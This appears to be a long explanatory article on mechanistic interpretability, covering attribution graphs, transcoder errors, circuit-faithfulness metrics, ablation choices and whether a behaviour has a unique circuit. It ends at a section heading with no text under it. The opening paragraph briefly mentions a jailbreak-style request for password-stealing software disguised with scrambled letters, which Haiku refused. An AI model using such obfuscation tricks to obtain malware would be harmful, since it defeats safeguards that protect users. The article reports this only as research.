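Error nodes can hide the step that a researcher wants to explain. Ameisen and colleagues asked Haiku for password-stealing software in a prompt with many scrambled letters. Haiku refused, but almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't trace how the model had recognised the request as harmful. Text of this kind was probably rare in the transcoder's training data. Jailbreak attempts are often deliberately unusual, so the graphs are likely to be least informative on some of the prompts that matter most for safety.

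Reconstruction errors were also larger in the production model, Haiku, than in the 18-layer research model. The largest transcoder for Haiku had a normalised error of 21.7%, compared with 11.5% for the research model, even though Haiku's transcoder had three times as many latents.

Attribution graphs also omit inactive latents, because an edge is the source's activation times a weight, which is zero when the source is inactive. But the output may depend on a latent being inactive. For example, Haiku has "can't answer" latents that are active by default on some questions. Latents for familiar names suppress them, so they are active for the invented name "Michael Batkin" but not for Michael Jordan. To explain why Haiku makes up an answer about someone it doesn't know, researchers have to find out what switched these latents off, but the standard graph doesn't include them.

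Ameisen and colleagues found the relevant inactive latents by comparing prompts with known and unknown names. This works well when researchers already suspect what to compare, but otherwise they must search tens of millions of inactive latents.

Long prompts are difficult because doubling the number of tokens roughly doubles the number of nodes and quadruples the number of possible edges. Yang and colleagues' transcoders for Gemma-3-4B allow up to 1,632 active latents per token across all layers. An image takes up 256 tokens, so it alone can add about 418,000 nodes.

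Memory sets a much lower limit in practice. Hanna and Ameisen kept at most the 7,500 most influential latents in each graph, and computing a graph then took no more than a minute or two, even for the 14B model. With transcoders like those for Gemma, more than 7,500 latents can be active on five tokens. The researchers consider the remaining latents unlikely to matter. This is reasonable if a few strong latents produce most of the effect, but the cap could remove a mechanism that depends on many weak ones.

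Even a complete graph covers only one prompt. The weights between latents are the same on every prompt, but because millions of latents share the model's residual stream, the weights are an unreliable guide to its general behaviour. Ameisen and colleagues found large weights between latents that were never active together in a large sample of text. These weights seem to be interference with no effect on what the model does. Weighting each connection by how often its two latents fire together removes many of them, but it also removes important inhibitory connections, because a latent that reliably suppresses another will never be active at the same time as it.

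### A test on a known mechanism

Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* tested the method on a mechanism that researchers had already worked out by other means, the one GPT-2 small uses for the "greater-than" task. In this task, the model completes sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17". Hanna, Liu and Variengien had shown in 2023 that certain MLP neurons raise the logits of years after the starting year and lower those of earlier years.

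Goodfire trained a cross-layer transcoder with 589,824 latents, built a graph for the 1711 sentence, and picked out the latents with the strongest edges to the most likely answers. The researchers then varied the starting year and measured which years each latent promoted.

They did find relevant latents with the graph, without the laborious experiments of the original study. Several of these latents fire just before the larger numbers in a sequence, in prices and measurements as well as dates. One also responded to a later date written in Roman numerals.

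The details matched less well. The latent with the strongest edge to the answer "18" mainly promoted years above 60, almost regardless of the starting year. It could promote 62 even when the war began in 1790. Another latent contributed only when the starting year was 11, which looks more like a lookup table entry than a comparison. A third, ranked 14th of 137, promoted small numbers, the opposite of what the task requires.

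Some latents had no clear counterpart in the earlier account. One promoted even numbers after odd starting years, and it fired most strongly in phrases such as "pros and cons", just before the contrasting word. This latent could be a real part of GPT-2's computation that the earlier study missed, or an artifact of the transcoder. Goodfire didn't intervene on the latents, so the experiment can't distinguish these possibilities.

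The measurements may explain some of the mismatch. The 2023 study combined results from many prompts, whereas Goodfire selected latents from one, so some of those latents probably matter only for 1711. Measuring each latent's effect on the logits separately also leaves out how later layers respond to it. But the task relies mainly on MLP blocks, which suits the method. The graph for induction, an equally well-understood mechanism that relies on attention, omitted the main step.

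## What makes a circuit faithful

Goodfire compared a circuit with the true mechanism for the greater-than task, but for most behaviours nobody knows the true mechanism. Researchers therefore usually switch off everything outside the circuit and measure how much of the behaviour remains. The result depends on how they switch those parts off, and a circuit can get a perfect score even if it computes the answer differently from the model.

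### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Let m be a score for the behaviour, such as the logit of the correct answer minus that of a wrong one, averaged over a set of prompts. Write m(M) for the full model's score, m(C) for the score when researchers ablate everything outside the circuit C, and m(∅) for the score when they ablate everything. Then

faithfulness(C) = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

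Faithfulness is 1 when a circuit on its own scores as well as the full model, and 0 when it does no better than an empty circuit.

Suppose the full model, with nothing ablated, scores 4.0. If researchers ablate by setting activations to zero, the ablated model scores 0.5 and the circuit scores 3.3, so the circuit's faithfulness is (3.3 − 0.5)/(4.0 − 0.5) = 0.8. If they use average activations instead, the ablated model scores 1.5 and the circuit scores 2.9, so the same circuit's faithfulness is (2.9 − 1.5)/(4.0 − 1.5) = 0.56.

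To test completeness, researchers instead ablate the circuit, keep everything else, and calculate the faithfulness of what remains. The ideal score is 0, because nothing outside a complete circuit can produce the behaviour. Suppose two attention heads can each supply the right answer alone. A circuit with only one of them has a faithfulness of 1, but so does the rest of the model, which still contains the other head, so the circuit is faithful but incomplete.

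A circuit is minimal if it contains no superfluous components. Some such requirement is necessary because the entire network is trivially faithful and complete, as *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) points out. A component should count as necessary if removing it lowers the score once researchers have also removed some other part of the circuit. Removing only one component at a time would be a worse test, because it would reject both heads in the example, since either can cover for the other.

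### Sparse feature circuits

In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025) built circuits from SAE latents and scored them this way. They studied how Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B make a verb agree with its subject. For example, after "The athlete that the managers like", the model should give "does" a higher probability than "do", although the nearest noun is plural.

"Sparse Feature Circuits" used SAEs on the attention outputs, the MLP outputs and the residual stream of every layer. It added the error terms back, as attribution graphs do, and treated each latent and each error term as a node that could be changed separately. A node's indirect effect is the change in the metric m when the node is set to the value it has on a second prompt, such as "The teachers" instead of "The teacher".

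Measuring this effect directly would take one run of the model per node. The team therefore used a linear approximation, which multiplies the gradient of m with respect to the node by the difference between the node's two values. Two forward passes and one backward pass give this estimate for all nodes at once.

The approximation fails where m does not change linearly with a latent's value. Suppose a latent has the value 0 on the first prompt and 3 on the second, and m rises by ReLU(a − 1) when the latent has the value a. The true effect is 2, but the gradient at 0 is zero, so the estimate is zero too. Averaging the gradient over ten points (0.3, 0.6 and so on up to 3) gives a much closer estimate. The gradient is 1 at the seven points above 1 and zero at the other three, so the estimate is 0.7 × 3 = 2.1. Marks and colleagues used this method, called integrated gradients, which needs more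 computation, because the simple one underestimated effects in the earliest layers. They then kept the nodes and edges whose estimated effects exceeded a threshold.

On sentences not used to find the circuits, latent circuits of about 100 nodes in Pythia and about 500 in Gemma accounted for most of the behaviour. Neuron circuits needed roughly 1,500 nodes in Pythia and 50,000 in Gemma to account for half of it. In the completeness test, ablating a few nodes of the latent circuits eliminated the behaviour, even with all error terms left in place, whereas the neuron circuits required ablating hundreds or thousands.

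Later evidence has weakened the comparison with neurons. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* reports that only about 100 MLP neurons were enough on the same agreement benchmark. The difference is probably partly because Marks and colleagues used "neuron" for any coordinate of an activation vector, including coordinates with no nonlinearity of their own.

The good scores also depend on the error terms. Each error node contains a whole vector, not a single number. When the team removed the residual-stream error nodes, the circuits performed much worse, and adding more latents could not restore the full model's performance. Removing only the attention and MLP error nodes did less harm. In the preprint, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) reported that the Pythia SAEs' errors made up only 1–15% of the variance.

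A circuit may depend on its error terms even if they don't contain the answer itself. *What is the functional role of SAE errors?*, a post on the Alignment Forum, tested a similar circuit in Gemma-2-2B. Ablating the residual error nodes destroyed the model's performance, but restoring a narrow group of latents in the later middle layers fully repaired it. The errors apparently matter because those latents depend on them. The post suggests that the errors contain intermediate results that the model spreads over several layers, though this remains a hypothesis.

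The faithfulness scores are easier to reach than they look because the team scored only the last two thirds of each circuit. They left out the first third because early layers mostly process particular words, and the test sentences contained new words. The score therefore covers little of how the model first recognises that "managers" is plural. The circuits that people read were also much smaller than the ones with high scores. To keep labelling manageable, the researchers chose an 86-node circuit for Pythia and a 223-node circuit for Gemma, each with a faithfulness of 0.21.

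The mechanisms in these small circuits make sense. Some latents detect whether the main subject is singular or plural and directly promote matching verbs. Others detect the end of the relative clause and help move the subject's number to the verb's position. Gemma also has latents that stay active throughout a noun phrase and track its number. But these mechanisms account for about a fifth of the behaviour, as measured by the circuit's score.

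*Scaling Sparse Feature Circuit Finding to Gemma 9B*, an interim report posted on a forum, reports a circuit that reaches 95% faithfulness with fewer than 20 latents. Its method places SAEs only in the residual stream, at intervals, and directly optimises which latents to keep. The model's ordinary layers run between the SAEs. Such a circuit can show what information passes through each SAE, but not how the layers in between transform it.

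### How the ablation changes the score

In 2024, Miller and colleagues listed six choices that researchers make when they test a circuit by ablation: how finely to divide the model, whether to cut components or single connections, what values to substitute, which tokens to intervene on, whether to destroy a signal or restore one, and whether to intervene on the circuit or on everything else. They compared seven published studies and found that no two had made the same six choices.

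The value used to replace activations outside the circuit matters because components often rely on a constant background signal. Suppose a component in the circuit outputs ReLU(s + c − 1), where s is the signal of interest and c comes from outside the circuit and always equals 1. In the intact model, s = 1 produces an output of 1. If researchers set everything outside the circuit to zero, c becomes 0 and so does the output, even though the circuit contains every component that handles s. Replacing those activations with their averages would keep both c and the output at 1.

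Miller and colleagues regard averages and values from other prompts as more principled replacements than zeros for this reason. But these values keep whatever the chosen prompts have in common, so the choice of prompts determines what information the circuit must supply. Their main example is a circuit in GPT-2 that completes sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for" with "Mary". If the replacement values come from sentences of the same form with other names, the parts outside the circuit still encode that form, so the circuit doesn't have to encode it.

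Ablating components also tests a different claim from ablating connections. "Interpretability in the Wild" specified which connections belonged to the "Mary" circuit, but tested the circuit by ablating whole attention heads. The remaining heads could therefore still pass information to each other through connections that the circuit supposedly doesn't use.

The formula for the score also varies. The usual score for this circuit divides its logit difference by the full model's, without first subtracting the ablated model's logit difference from both. With the invented numbers above, this gives 0.825 and 0.725 instead of 0.8 and 0.56, so the same change of ablation appears to matter much less. Miller and colleagues concluded that published scores reflect the researchers' choices as well as the circuits.

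Later benchmarks removed some of this freedom. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (Geng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes two kinds. MIB (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) standardises the evaluation of methods for locating circuits. InterpBench supplies small, partly artificial models with circuits that researchers know in advance. A common procedure makes comparisons fairer, but it doesn't settle which ablation is right. Everyone would agree on 0.8 for the example circuit if a benchmark prescribed zeros, or on 0.56 if it prescribed averages.

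### When the worse circuit scores higher

Unstable scores could still be useful if they ranked circuits correctly. Geng and colleagues tested the rankings on four behaviours in pretrained language models, including the "Mary" and greater-than tasks, and on ten InterpBench models.

They compared two circuits of the same size, so that neither had an advantage from containing more of the model. They scored each circuit's faithfulness on 100 prompts, based on the KL divergence between its output and the full model's. On 100 held-out prompts, they measured how often each circuit gave the same answer as the full model or, for the greater-than task, how often it answered correctly. They called a pair misranked if the circuit that did worse on the held-out prompts had the higher faithfulness score.

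In one experiment they made the circuits themselves, by taking a known circuit and swapping some of its components for others. In another they used four automatic methods to find circuits. EAP estimates each connection's effect from gradients, and EAP-IG from integrated gradients. ACDC removes connections using activation patching, and Edge-SP learns by optimisation which connections to keep. The table gives the automatic methods' results for the four behaviours in pretrained models. The number in brackets is how many percentage points worse the higher-scoring circuit did on held-out prompts, averaged over the misranked pairs.

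| Method | Values from other prompts | Average values | Zeros |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 15.9% (1.8) | 23.1% (2.6) | 44.1% (4.1) |
| EAP-IG | 24.4% (1.1) | 46.2% (1.5) | 37.6% (1.4) |
| ACDC | 20.6% (0.9) | 25.2% (1.3) | 39.9% (1.4) |
| Edge-SP | 13.2% (2.0) | 18.8% (4.3) | 42.9% (11.8) |

The first column is the fairest test, because the held-out measurement also filled in values from other prompts. In that column, the worse circuit scored higher in 13–24% of pairs, though it was usually only slightly worse. With 100 prompts and three replacement prompts for each, a difference of one percentage point is 3 answers out of 300, so chance must account for some of these reversals. It can't account for all of them, because among the circuits the team made by hand, 333 of the 2,879 misranked pairs in this condition differed by at least 5 points.

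The high rates for zeros are harder to interpret. They show that ablating with zeros often ranks circuits differently from ablating with values from other prompts, as one would expect from Miller's findings. They don't prove that zeros give the wrong ranking unless the held-out measurement gives the right one, and that measurement is itself an ablation test. Geng and colleagues acknowledge that a circuit can match the model's answers without recovering the mechanism.

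Some gaps are still alarmingly large. On the greater-than task, scoring the hand-made circuits with zero ablation misranked 53% of pairs, which is no better than chance. In the misranked pairs, the higher-scoring circuit did 25.5 points worse on average.

Changing the formula helped little. In the first column's condition, scores based on logit or probability differences misranked 16% and 18% of the pairs found by the automatic methods, about as many as KL did. The researchers attribute this to "context distortion": the circuit's components receive inputs from outside the circuit that they would never receive in the intact model, like the missing c in the earlier example. A circuit can then outscore another because it tolerates the replacements better.

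To check this explanation, they took 100 pairs that were misranked on both sets of prompts, restored the intact model's signals on some connections outside the two circuits, and recalculated the scores. For 96 pairs, they found a set of connections that corrected the ranking on both sets of prompts. Restoring about 5% of the candidate groups of connections, typically all those leading into a single component, was enough for 60 pairs.

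This is fairly good evidence that the replacements cause the wrong rankings, although the search allowed up to 50 attempts per pair and would have found some corrections by luck. It doesn't provide a better score, because the restored signals may contain information that the circuit should have computed itself, and restoring all of them would give back the full model.

### Why one prompt says little

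A faithfulness score can be almost meaningless when it is measured on a single prompt instead of averaged over many. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (Wu, Tonin and Cevher, 2026) measures unfaithfulness, the distance of faithfulness from its ideal value of 1. For one prompt in GPT-2 small, a circuit of 31 connections had an unfaithfulness of 0.27, and adding more connections raised it to about 80.

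A circuit can become hundreds of times less faithful when it includes more of the model, which shouldn't happen, partly because contributions cancel. Suppose four connections contribute +6, −5, +4 and −4 to the output, for a total of 1. As they enter the circuit one by one, its output is 6, 1, 5 and 1, so its unfaithfulness (the distance from the total) is 5, 0, 4 and 0. The circuit with two connections scores perfectly only because the two missing contributions happen to cancel. Wu and colleagues therefore also report, for each circuit size, the worst unfaithfulness at that size or any larger one.

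Faithfulness scores can also become extreme when the full model's output barely changes between the two versions of a prompt, because the metric divides by that change. If a circuit misses the change by 0.02, its unfaithfulness is 0.04 when the change is 0.5, but 20 when the change is 0.001. Wu and colleagues found that extreme values came mostly from prompts with changes near zero. Before division, the gap between circuit and model tended to be larger on prompts with larger changes.

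Division is only part of the explanation, because circuits of a fixed size do capture a smaller share of the model's behaviour on these weak prompts. When a model responds weakly, its most important connections contribute much less and its minor ones only slightly less, so the minor connections outside the circuit make up more of the total.

Researchers can reduce this problem by averaging before they divide, as Marks and colleagues do. Suppose the full model's output changes by 2 on one prompt and by 0.01 on another, while the circuit's changes by 1.8 and 0.1. The separate scores, 0.9 and 10, average 5.45, but the ratio of the averages is 0.95. But opposite errors can cancel. If the model's output changes by 2 on both prompts and the circuit's changes by 3 on one and 1 on the other, the ratio is a perfect 1.

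### How a transcoder can compute something else

Every score described so far compares outputs. Mechanistic faithfulness also requires the explanation to reach the output by the same computation as the model. Anthropic's Chris Olah argues that researchers underestimated this problem when they moved from SAEs to transcoders. An SAE only describes activations, but a transcoder's latents stand for steps in a computation, and those steps can be wrong even when the output is right.

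In an informal note that he describes as very preliminary, Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, gives a simple example. A small network replaces each coordinate of its input by its absolute value:

yᵢ = ReLU(xᵢ) + ReLU(−xᵢ)

Most coordinates are zero on any given input. A sparse transcoder trained on such data learns almost exactly these latents, one for each coordinate and sign. Olah then repeated a single input, p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, …), in the training data. When p made up 5% of the data, the transcoder learned an extra latent that fires on p and outputs p, and the latents for the first three coordinates stopped firing on p. The network processes p like any other input, so the transcoder memorised an input that the network hadn't.

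An example with made-up weights shows why training favors this solution. The extra latent is ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 2), which equals 1 on p and writes 1 to each of the first three coordinates. The latent for positive values of x₁ becomes ReLU(x₁ − x₂ − x₃), and those for x₂ and x₃ change in the same way.

| First three coordinates of the input | Correct output | Active latents, correct transcoder | Output, memorising transcoder | Active latents, memorising transcoder |
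|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0) | 1 | (1, 0, 0) | 1 |
| (1, 1, 1) | (1, 1, 1) | 3 | (1, 1, 1) | 1 |
| (1, 1, 0) | (1, 1, 0) | 2 | (0, 0, 0) | 0 |

Suppose the sparsity penalty is 0.1 for each active latent. Memorising p lowers the loss by 0.2 whenever p appears, or by an average of 0.01 per training example if p makes up 5% of the data. On (1, 1, 0), memorising adds a squared error of 2 but lowers the penalty by 0.2, so the loss rises by 1.8. The memorising transcoder therefore has the lower loss as long as inputs like (1, 1, 0) make up less than about one in 180 training examples. When coordinates are rarely active, two of these three coordinates will seldom be active together.

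The saving is proportional to the size of the penalty and to how often p appears. This agrees with Olah's experiments, in which the product of the two determined whether such latents formed. Language models train on text that contains many repeated passages, and they probably memorise some of them. A transcoder latent for a memorised passage would be correct, but we can't tell from the transcoder alone whether the model has memorised the passage.

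Ordinary transcoders can take only limited shortcuts of this kind because each one has to predict the true output of a single MLP block. Olah compares this to forcing two sorting programs to have the same memory contents after every step, which would probably make them the same program. Cross-layer transcoders can take more shortcuts because a latent can write to several later layers. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* reports that in a toy model of Boolean logic, these transcoders can turn a chain of steps into a sum of single steps, and that common sparsity penalties can encourage this.

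A cross-layer transcoder can reproduce a model's outputs and still misrepresent how the model computes them. Suppose a model's first layer writes m when A and B are both present, and its second layer writes y when m and C are both present. When A, B and C are all present, a correct dictionary has two active latents, one for each step. A cross-layer transcoder can produce the same outputs with one first-layer latent that fires on A, B and C together and writes m to the first layer's output and y to the second's. Another first-layer latent can write m alone when A and B are present without C. The outputs are correct at both layers, but the graph shows y coming directly from the inputs instead of through m.

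The paper also gives preliminary evidence from real language models, where cross-layer and per-layer transcoders sometimes suggest sharply different circuits for the same behaviour. One example could be the chain of Copenhagen latents that Ameisen's cross-layer transcoder collapsed into one layer. If two dictionaries give conflicting circuits, at least one dictionary is wrong or incomplete, but the difference alone doesn't show which.

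### Matching derivatives

Olah's proposed remedy uses the Jacobian, the table of derivatives that shows how a small change in each input coordinate affects each output coordinate. The memorising transcoder in the example matches the network's output at p, but its derivatives there are different. If x₁ rises from 1 to 1.1, the network's output changes from (1, 1, 1) to (1.1, 1, 1), while the transcoder's changes to (1.1, 1.1, 1.1) because its one active latent writes to all three coordinates.

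Training can penalise this difference:

extra loss = ‖J_MLP − J_TC‖²

where the squares of all entries add up. At p, the network's Jacobian for the first three coordinates has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, while the transcoder's consists entirely of ones. Six entries differ by 1, so the extra loss is 6, which easily outweighs the 0.2 saved on sparsity unless the new term has a very small weight. Computing the whole Jacobian would be far too expensive for a large model. Olah instead multiplies both Jacobians by random vectors and compares the results, which gives the same penalty on average and is cheap.

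In the toy problem, this removed the memorising latent, though the latents for the three coordinates remained slightly distorted. One weakness Olah points out is that a transcoder can get around the method by using latents that have large weights but barely fire, since these change the derivative a lot and add little to an L1 penalty. A penalty closer to a count of active latents reduces the advantage of using them.

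The second, more fundamental weakness is that a perfect match may not be desirable if the model stores features in superposition. Suppose a feature is spread over ten neurons that also represent other things. When the feature is active, the MLP block's Jacobian contains one large effect that belongs to the feature and nine small ones that belong to the neurons' other uses. A transcoder that reproduced all ten would be copying interference as well as the feature's effect. Even a good transcoder should therefore show some mismatch, which makes it hard to say how much is too much. The toy result also provides little evidence about whether derivative matching works for real transcoders.

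### Tests that can separate two mechanisms

New inputs expose the memorising transcoder if they include something like (1, 1, 0). Held-out inputs from the training distribution probably wouldn't include one, because the shortcut keeps the training loss low only if such inputs are rare. Most held-out tests of circuits have this limitation, since researchers generate the new prompts from the same sentence templates as the old ones. Wu and colleagues found that GPT-2 small uses almost entirely different connections for some templates of a single task, so success on one template is weak evidence of success on another.

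In the A, B and C example, testing different inputs cannot distinguish the model's mechanism from the cross-layer transcoder's, because the transcoder gives the right output for all eight combinations. Intervening on the intermediate result, m, does distinguish them. If researchers erase m after the first layer, the model no longer produces y, because its second layer needs m, but the transcoder still does, because its first-layer latent has already supplied y.

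A derivative is the effect of a very small intervention, so derivatives taken with respect to m can reveal the same difference. But derivatives can also agree by accident at a single point. At x = 1, the functions x² and 2x − 1 have the same value and the same derivative, but at x = 3 they give 9 and 5. Larger interventions would reveal this difference, but they risk pushing the model into states it never reaches on ordinary text, where context distortion becomes a problem. Researchers would have to compare the effects of interventions of several sizes on many inputs to rule out both kinds of accidental agreement.

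In their 2024 preprint, Marks and colleagues ran a practical test that combines an intervention with unfamiliar inputs. They trained a classifier on Pythia-70M's activations to tell professors' biographies from nurses', using only male professors and female nurses, so the classifier could not distinguish profession from gender. They then found the classifier's circuit of 67 latents, judged from the latents' behaviour that 55 were unrelated to profession, and ablated those 55. On data that also included female professors and male nurses, accuracy for profession rose from 61.9% to 88.5%, and agreement with gender fell from 87.4% to 54.0%, close to chance.

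A high faithfulness score would not have guaranteed this result, because the labels had to predict what would happen with kinds of people absent from the training data. The test is much stronger evidence for the choice and labelling of the latents than for the connections between them, because ablating a latent for gender removes its influence even if the circuit's arrows show the wrong path from that latent to the output.

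## Whether a behaviour has only one circuit

More than one circuit for the same behaviour can pass the tests in the previous section. Researchers often speak of "the circuit" for a behaviour after running one search method on one set of prompts. When they search again with other settings, or deliberately look for alternatives, they often find a different circuit.

Three claims are easy to confuse here: that two circuits are both faithful, that they share few parts, and that they use different algorithms. A small made-up network shows how these claims come apart. It takes two inputs, A and B, each 0 or 1, and should answer "yes" when exactly one of them is 1. Its four hidden neurons form two pairs:

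counting pair = ReLU(A + B) − 2 × ReLU(A + B − 1)

difference pair = ReLU(A − B) + ReLU(B − A)

The network adds the two results and answers "yes" if the total is above 0.5.

| A, B | Counting pair | Difference pair | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 1, 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Each pair answers correctly on every input when the other pair is set to zero, so both circuits are faithful. They share no neurons and use different algorithms. One counts the inputs that are 1 and corrects the count when both are, while the other checks whether either input exceeds the other. If the network instead had two copies of the counting pair, the two circuits would use the same algorithm but still share no neurons.

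Researchers usually measure overlap as intersection over union, the number of parts in both circuits divided by the number in at least one. If two circuits have 200 edges (connections between components) each and share 20, they have 380 different edges in total, so their overlap is 20/380, or about 5%. The score also depends on the circuits' relative sizes, so a 20-edge circuit that lies entirely inside a 200-edge circuit has an overlap of only 10%.

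### Checking every explanation of a small network

Méloux, Maniu and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, asked whether the standard criteria single out one explanation of a behaviour. They used small MLPs trained on Boolean functions, where they could check every candidate. They followed both of the usual strategies: finding a circuit and then interpreting it, and proposing an algorithm and then looking for it in the network.

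Neither strategy gave a unique answer. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) summarises the results as several circuits with zero error, several interpretations of each circuit, and several algorithms that matched the same network causally. The number of valid explanations grew dramatically with the size of the network. The evidence that researchers accept does not determine which explanation is right, a problem called non-identifiability.

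The counting pair is a circuit with two possible interpretations. Its first neuron takes the value 0, 1 or 2, which one person could read as a count. Another person could read both 1 and 2 as "A or B" and the second neuron as "A and B", and describe the circuit as "or, but not both". Both descriptions give the right output for all four inputs. They also agree if someone sets each neuron to any value it normally takes.

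Small Boolean networks may exaggerate the problem, because four inputs can rule out only a limited number of explanations. A language model's behaviour on varied text should rule out more, but a language model also has far more possible circuits.

### Faithful circuits with little overlap

In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) looked for competing circuits in GPT-2 small. Their main example was the "Mary" task, in which the model has to name the person John bought flowers for.

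Their search gives each edge e an adjustable score l_e, which sets the probability σ(l_e) of keeping that edge. Training favours circuits that are accurate, small and complete. After finding one circuit, the researchers run the search again with an extra penalty:

overlap loss = (1/|E|) Σ σ(l_e), summed over the edges of the earlier circuit

where |E| is the number of edges in the whole model. Reusing an edge now increases the loss, so the search prefers a new route if one works equally well.

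The paper found two circuits, with 1,158 and 1,289 edges, that each chose the right name every time when all edges outside it were set to zero. The circuits shared 96 edges, an overlap of 4.1%. Two random circuits of these sizes would share about 46 edges. On eight other benchmark tasks, the pairs of circuits overlapped by 5–11%, and each circuit was at least 91% accurate.

This is partly because accuracy is an easy test to pass. Suppose 20 edges each add 1 to the correct name's lead over the wrong one. Any ten of them are enough to produce the right name, and so are the other ten, although the model adds up all 20. Chen and colleagues prove more generally that if the edges' effects are roughly additive and the right answer wins by a clear margin, many different subsets will produce the same answer. The circuits therefore look more like different samples of the terms in one large sum than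 like separate mechanisms.

A stricter test should therefore leave fewer alternatives, and another of their experiments suggests that it does. In that experiment, which used a different search method, the two least similar circuits for the "Mary" task overlapped by 6% when circuits only had to get the task right, and by 34% when they had to match the model's probabilities for the whole vocabulary.

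The few edges the two circuits share may also be important. Removing the smaller circuit's edges from the full model cut accuracy to 46%, about chance, even though 1,193 of the other circuit's 1,289 edges remained. Either that circuit depends on the 96 shared edges, or the rest of the model interferes with it.

Across 20 runs of the penalised search, 7,382 edges appeared in at least one circuit, but only 11 appeared in all of them. Chen and colleagues take this as evidence against a common core. But 20 random circuits of the same size, each with about 3% of the model's edges, would almost certainly have had no edge in common. The 11 shared edges alone were more than 90% accurate, and three of them reached 86.7%. Those three form a path from the token embeddings through the first MLP block and one late attention head to the output.

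The researchers argue that even these three edges are not indispensable. Cutting any one of them in the full model left accuracy at 99.8% or higher, but cutting any two reduced it to about 31%. Testing edges one at a time therefore badly understates their importance. The three edges also can't matter only as a chain, because cutting any one of them would then have broken it.

The search also found good circuits without any of the three edges, but only when the task was limited to one of its two sentence forms. When the task included both forms, circuits without these edges were right 52% of the time. Within a single form, the correct name is always in the same position, either first or second, so a circuit could succeed by always outputting the name in that position, regardless of who is buying flowers for whom.

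### Whether a circuit fits every prompt and only one task

A circuit search usually averages over many prompts, which can hide differences between them. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, therefore found a separate circuit for each of 1,000 prompts per task. Each circuit consisted of the 10% of parts with the largest estimated effects. They defined the task's circuit as all the parts that appeared in at least half of the per-prompt circuits.

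They measured consistency and specificity. Consistency is the average share of a prompt's circuit that belongs to the task's circuit. If 18 of the 24 parts in a prompt's circuit belong to the task's circuit, that prompt's share is 75%. Specificity compares the damage to a task from ablating its own circuit with the average damage from ablating other tasks' circuits. If a model loses 60 points of accuracy on addition when researchers ablate the addition circuit, and an average of 35 when they ablate other tasks' circuits, the specificity gap is 25 points.

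The six tasks included addition, Boolean logic, the "Mary" task and science questions. The five models had up to 4 billion parameters. The researchers also built circuits from SAE latents for one of the models, Gemma-2-2B.

| Parts of the circuit | Models | Consistency | Specificity gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention heads and MLP blocks | All five | 88.6% | 0.7 |
| Neurons | All five | 3.9% | 29.4 |
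| Neurons | Gemma-2-2B | 9.4% | 29.7 |
| SAE latents | Gemma-2-2B | 17.3% | 28.3 |

For all five models together, the consistency figures are medians and the gaps are in percentage points of accuracy. For Gemma alone, the consistency figures are means and the gaps are percentages of normal accuracy.

Circuits made of heads and MLP blocks are consistent but hardly specific to a task. Much of this low specificity comes from how the parts are chosen, at least in Gemma. The top 10% is 24 parts. On average, 20 to 24 of them are MLP blocks, depending on the task, and the model has only 26 MLP blocks, so circuits for different tasks have to be nearly the same. Li and Subramani also point out that the models themselves may be less specific because they reuse general-purpose parts for many tasks.

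Neuron circuits have the opposite problem, and SAE latents improve on them only a little. Most of the gain in consistency came from addition, where consistency rose from 4% to 41%. Making the SAE dictionary four times as wide did not help. Latent circuits were about a tenth the size of neuron circuits, which makes them easier to read, but training the SAE with another random seed would change the dictionary.

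On the "Mary" task, ablating the 256 latents in the task's circuit left Gemma's accuracy at 100%. Ablating each prompt's own top latents instead lowered the log-probability of the correct name by 12 to 20 nats. Li and Subramani conclude that the shared latents represent the sentence template, while the latents that select the name differ from prompt to prompt. A single latent circuit for the whole task would therefore leave out the latents that select the name.

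In one comparison, the circuits found depended more on the method than on the task. Two ways of estimating the effects of attention heads and MLP blocks gave circuits for the same task that overlapped by 23% on average. The circuits that one of these methods gave for different tasks overlapped by 56%.

### Different circuits for the same computation

Bayat Makou and colleagues tested whether such differences reflect different computations. In their copying task, a model sees a random sequence such as "A B C D", then some other tokens, then "A B C", and should continue with "D". The rule is the same whichever tokens appear. The researchers drew the tokens from four frequency bands, from rare to very common, and added a mixed control condition. They ran three searches per condition on each of five Pythia models, which ranged from 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, and extracted 75 circuits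 in total.

Circuits from different bands overlapped by 76% in the smallest model and 37% in the largest. Circuits from repeated searches within one band overlapped only slightly more, at 79% and 39%. The circuits also worked on each other's prompts. In the largest model, they were 88% accurate on prompts from their own band and 86% accurate on prompts from the others. The researchers call this "phantom specialization", because the circuits look specialised for a band but don't behave that way.

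In the models with more than 70 million parameters, keeping only the edges common to all five conditions reduced accuracy. Keeping the edges that appeared in at least three conditions recovered at least 99% of the lost accuracy. The edges common to all five include most of the known copying mechanism, which relies on induction heads.

Such a comparison is informative only if it can detect different computations when they exist. To test this, the researchers trained small transformers with a cue token that signalled whether to copy from the prompt or answer from a memorised table. In six of these models, separate ablations confirmed that the two rules relied on different components. Circuits for the two rules overlapped by 21%, compared with 79% for circuits from repeated searches on the same rule, and edges specific to one rule did not help with the other.

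The evidence for identical computation is less direct than it seems. The researchers also swapped internal states between prompts from different bands, and in the four larger models the output followed the swapped state at least 94% of the time. But that result is for the layer where the swap worked best, which was at least four fifths of the way through each model. By then the state may already contain the answer, in which case swapping it would change the output however the model had computed it.

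The circuits were not fully interchangeable either. In the largest model, circuits found with the rarer tokens were 92% accurate on the more common ones, but those found with the more common tokens were only 72% accurate on the rarer ones. The rare-token circuits were larger, which probably explains much of the difference.

### Varying the analyst's choices

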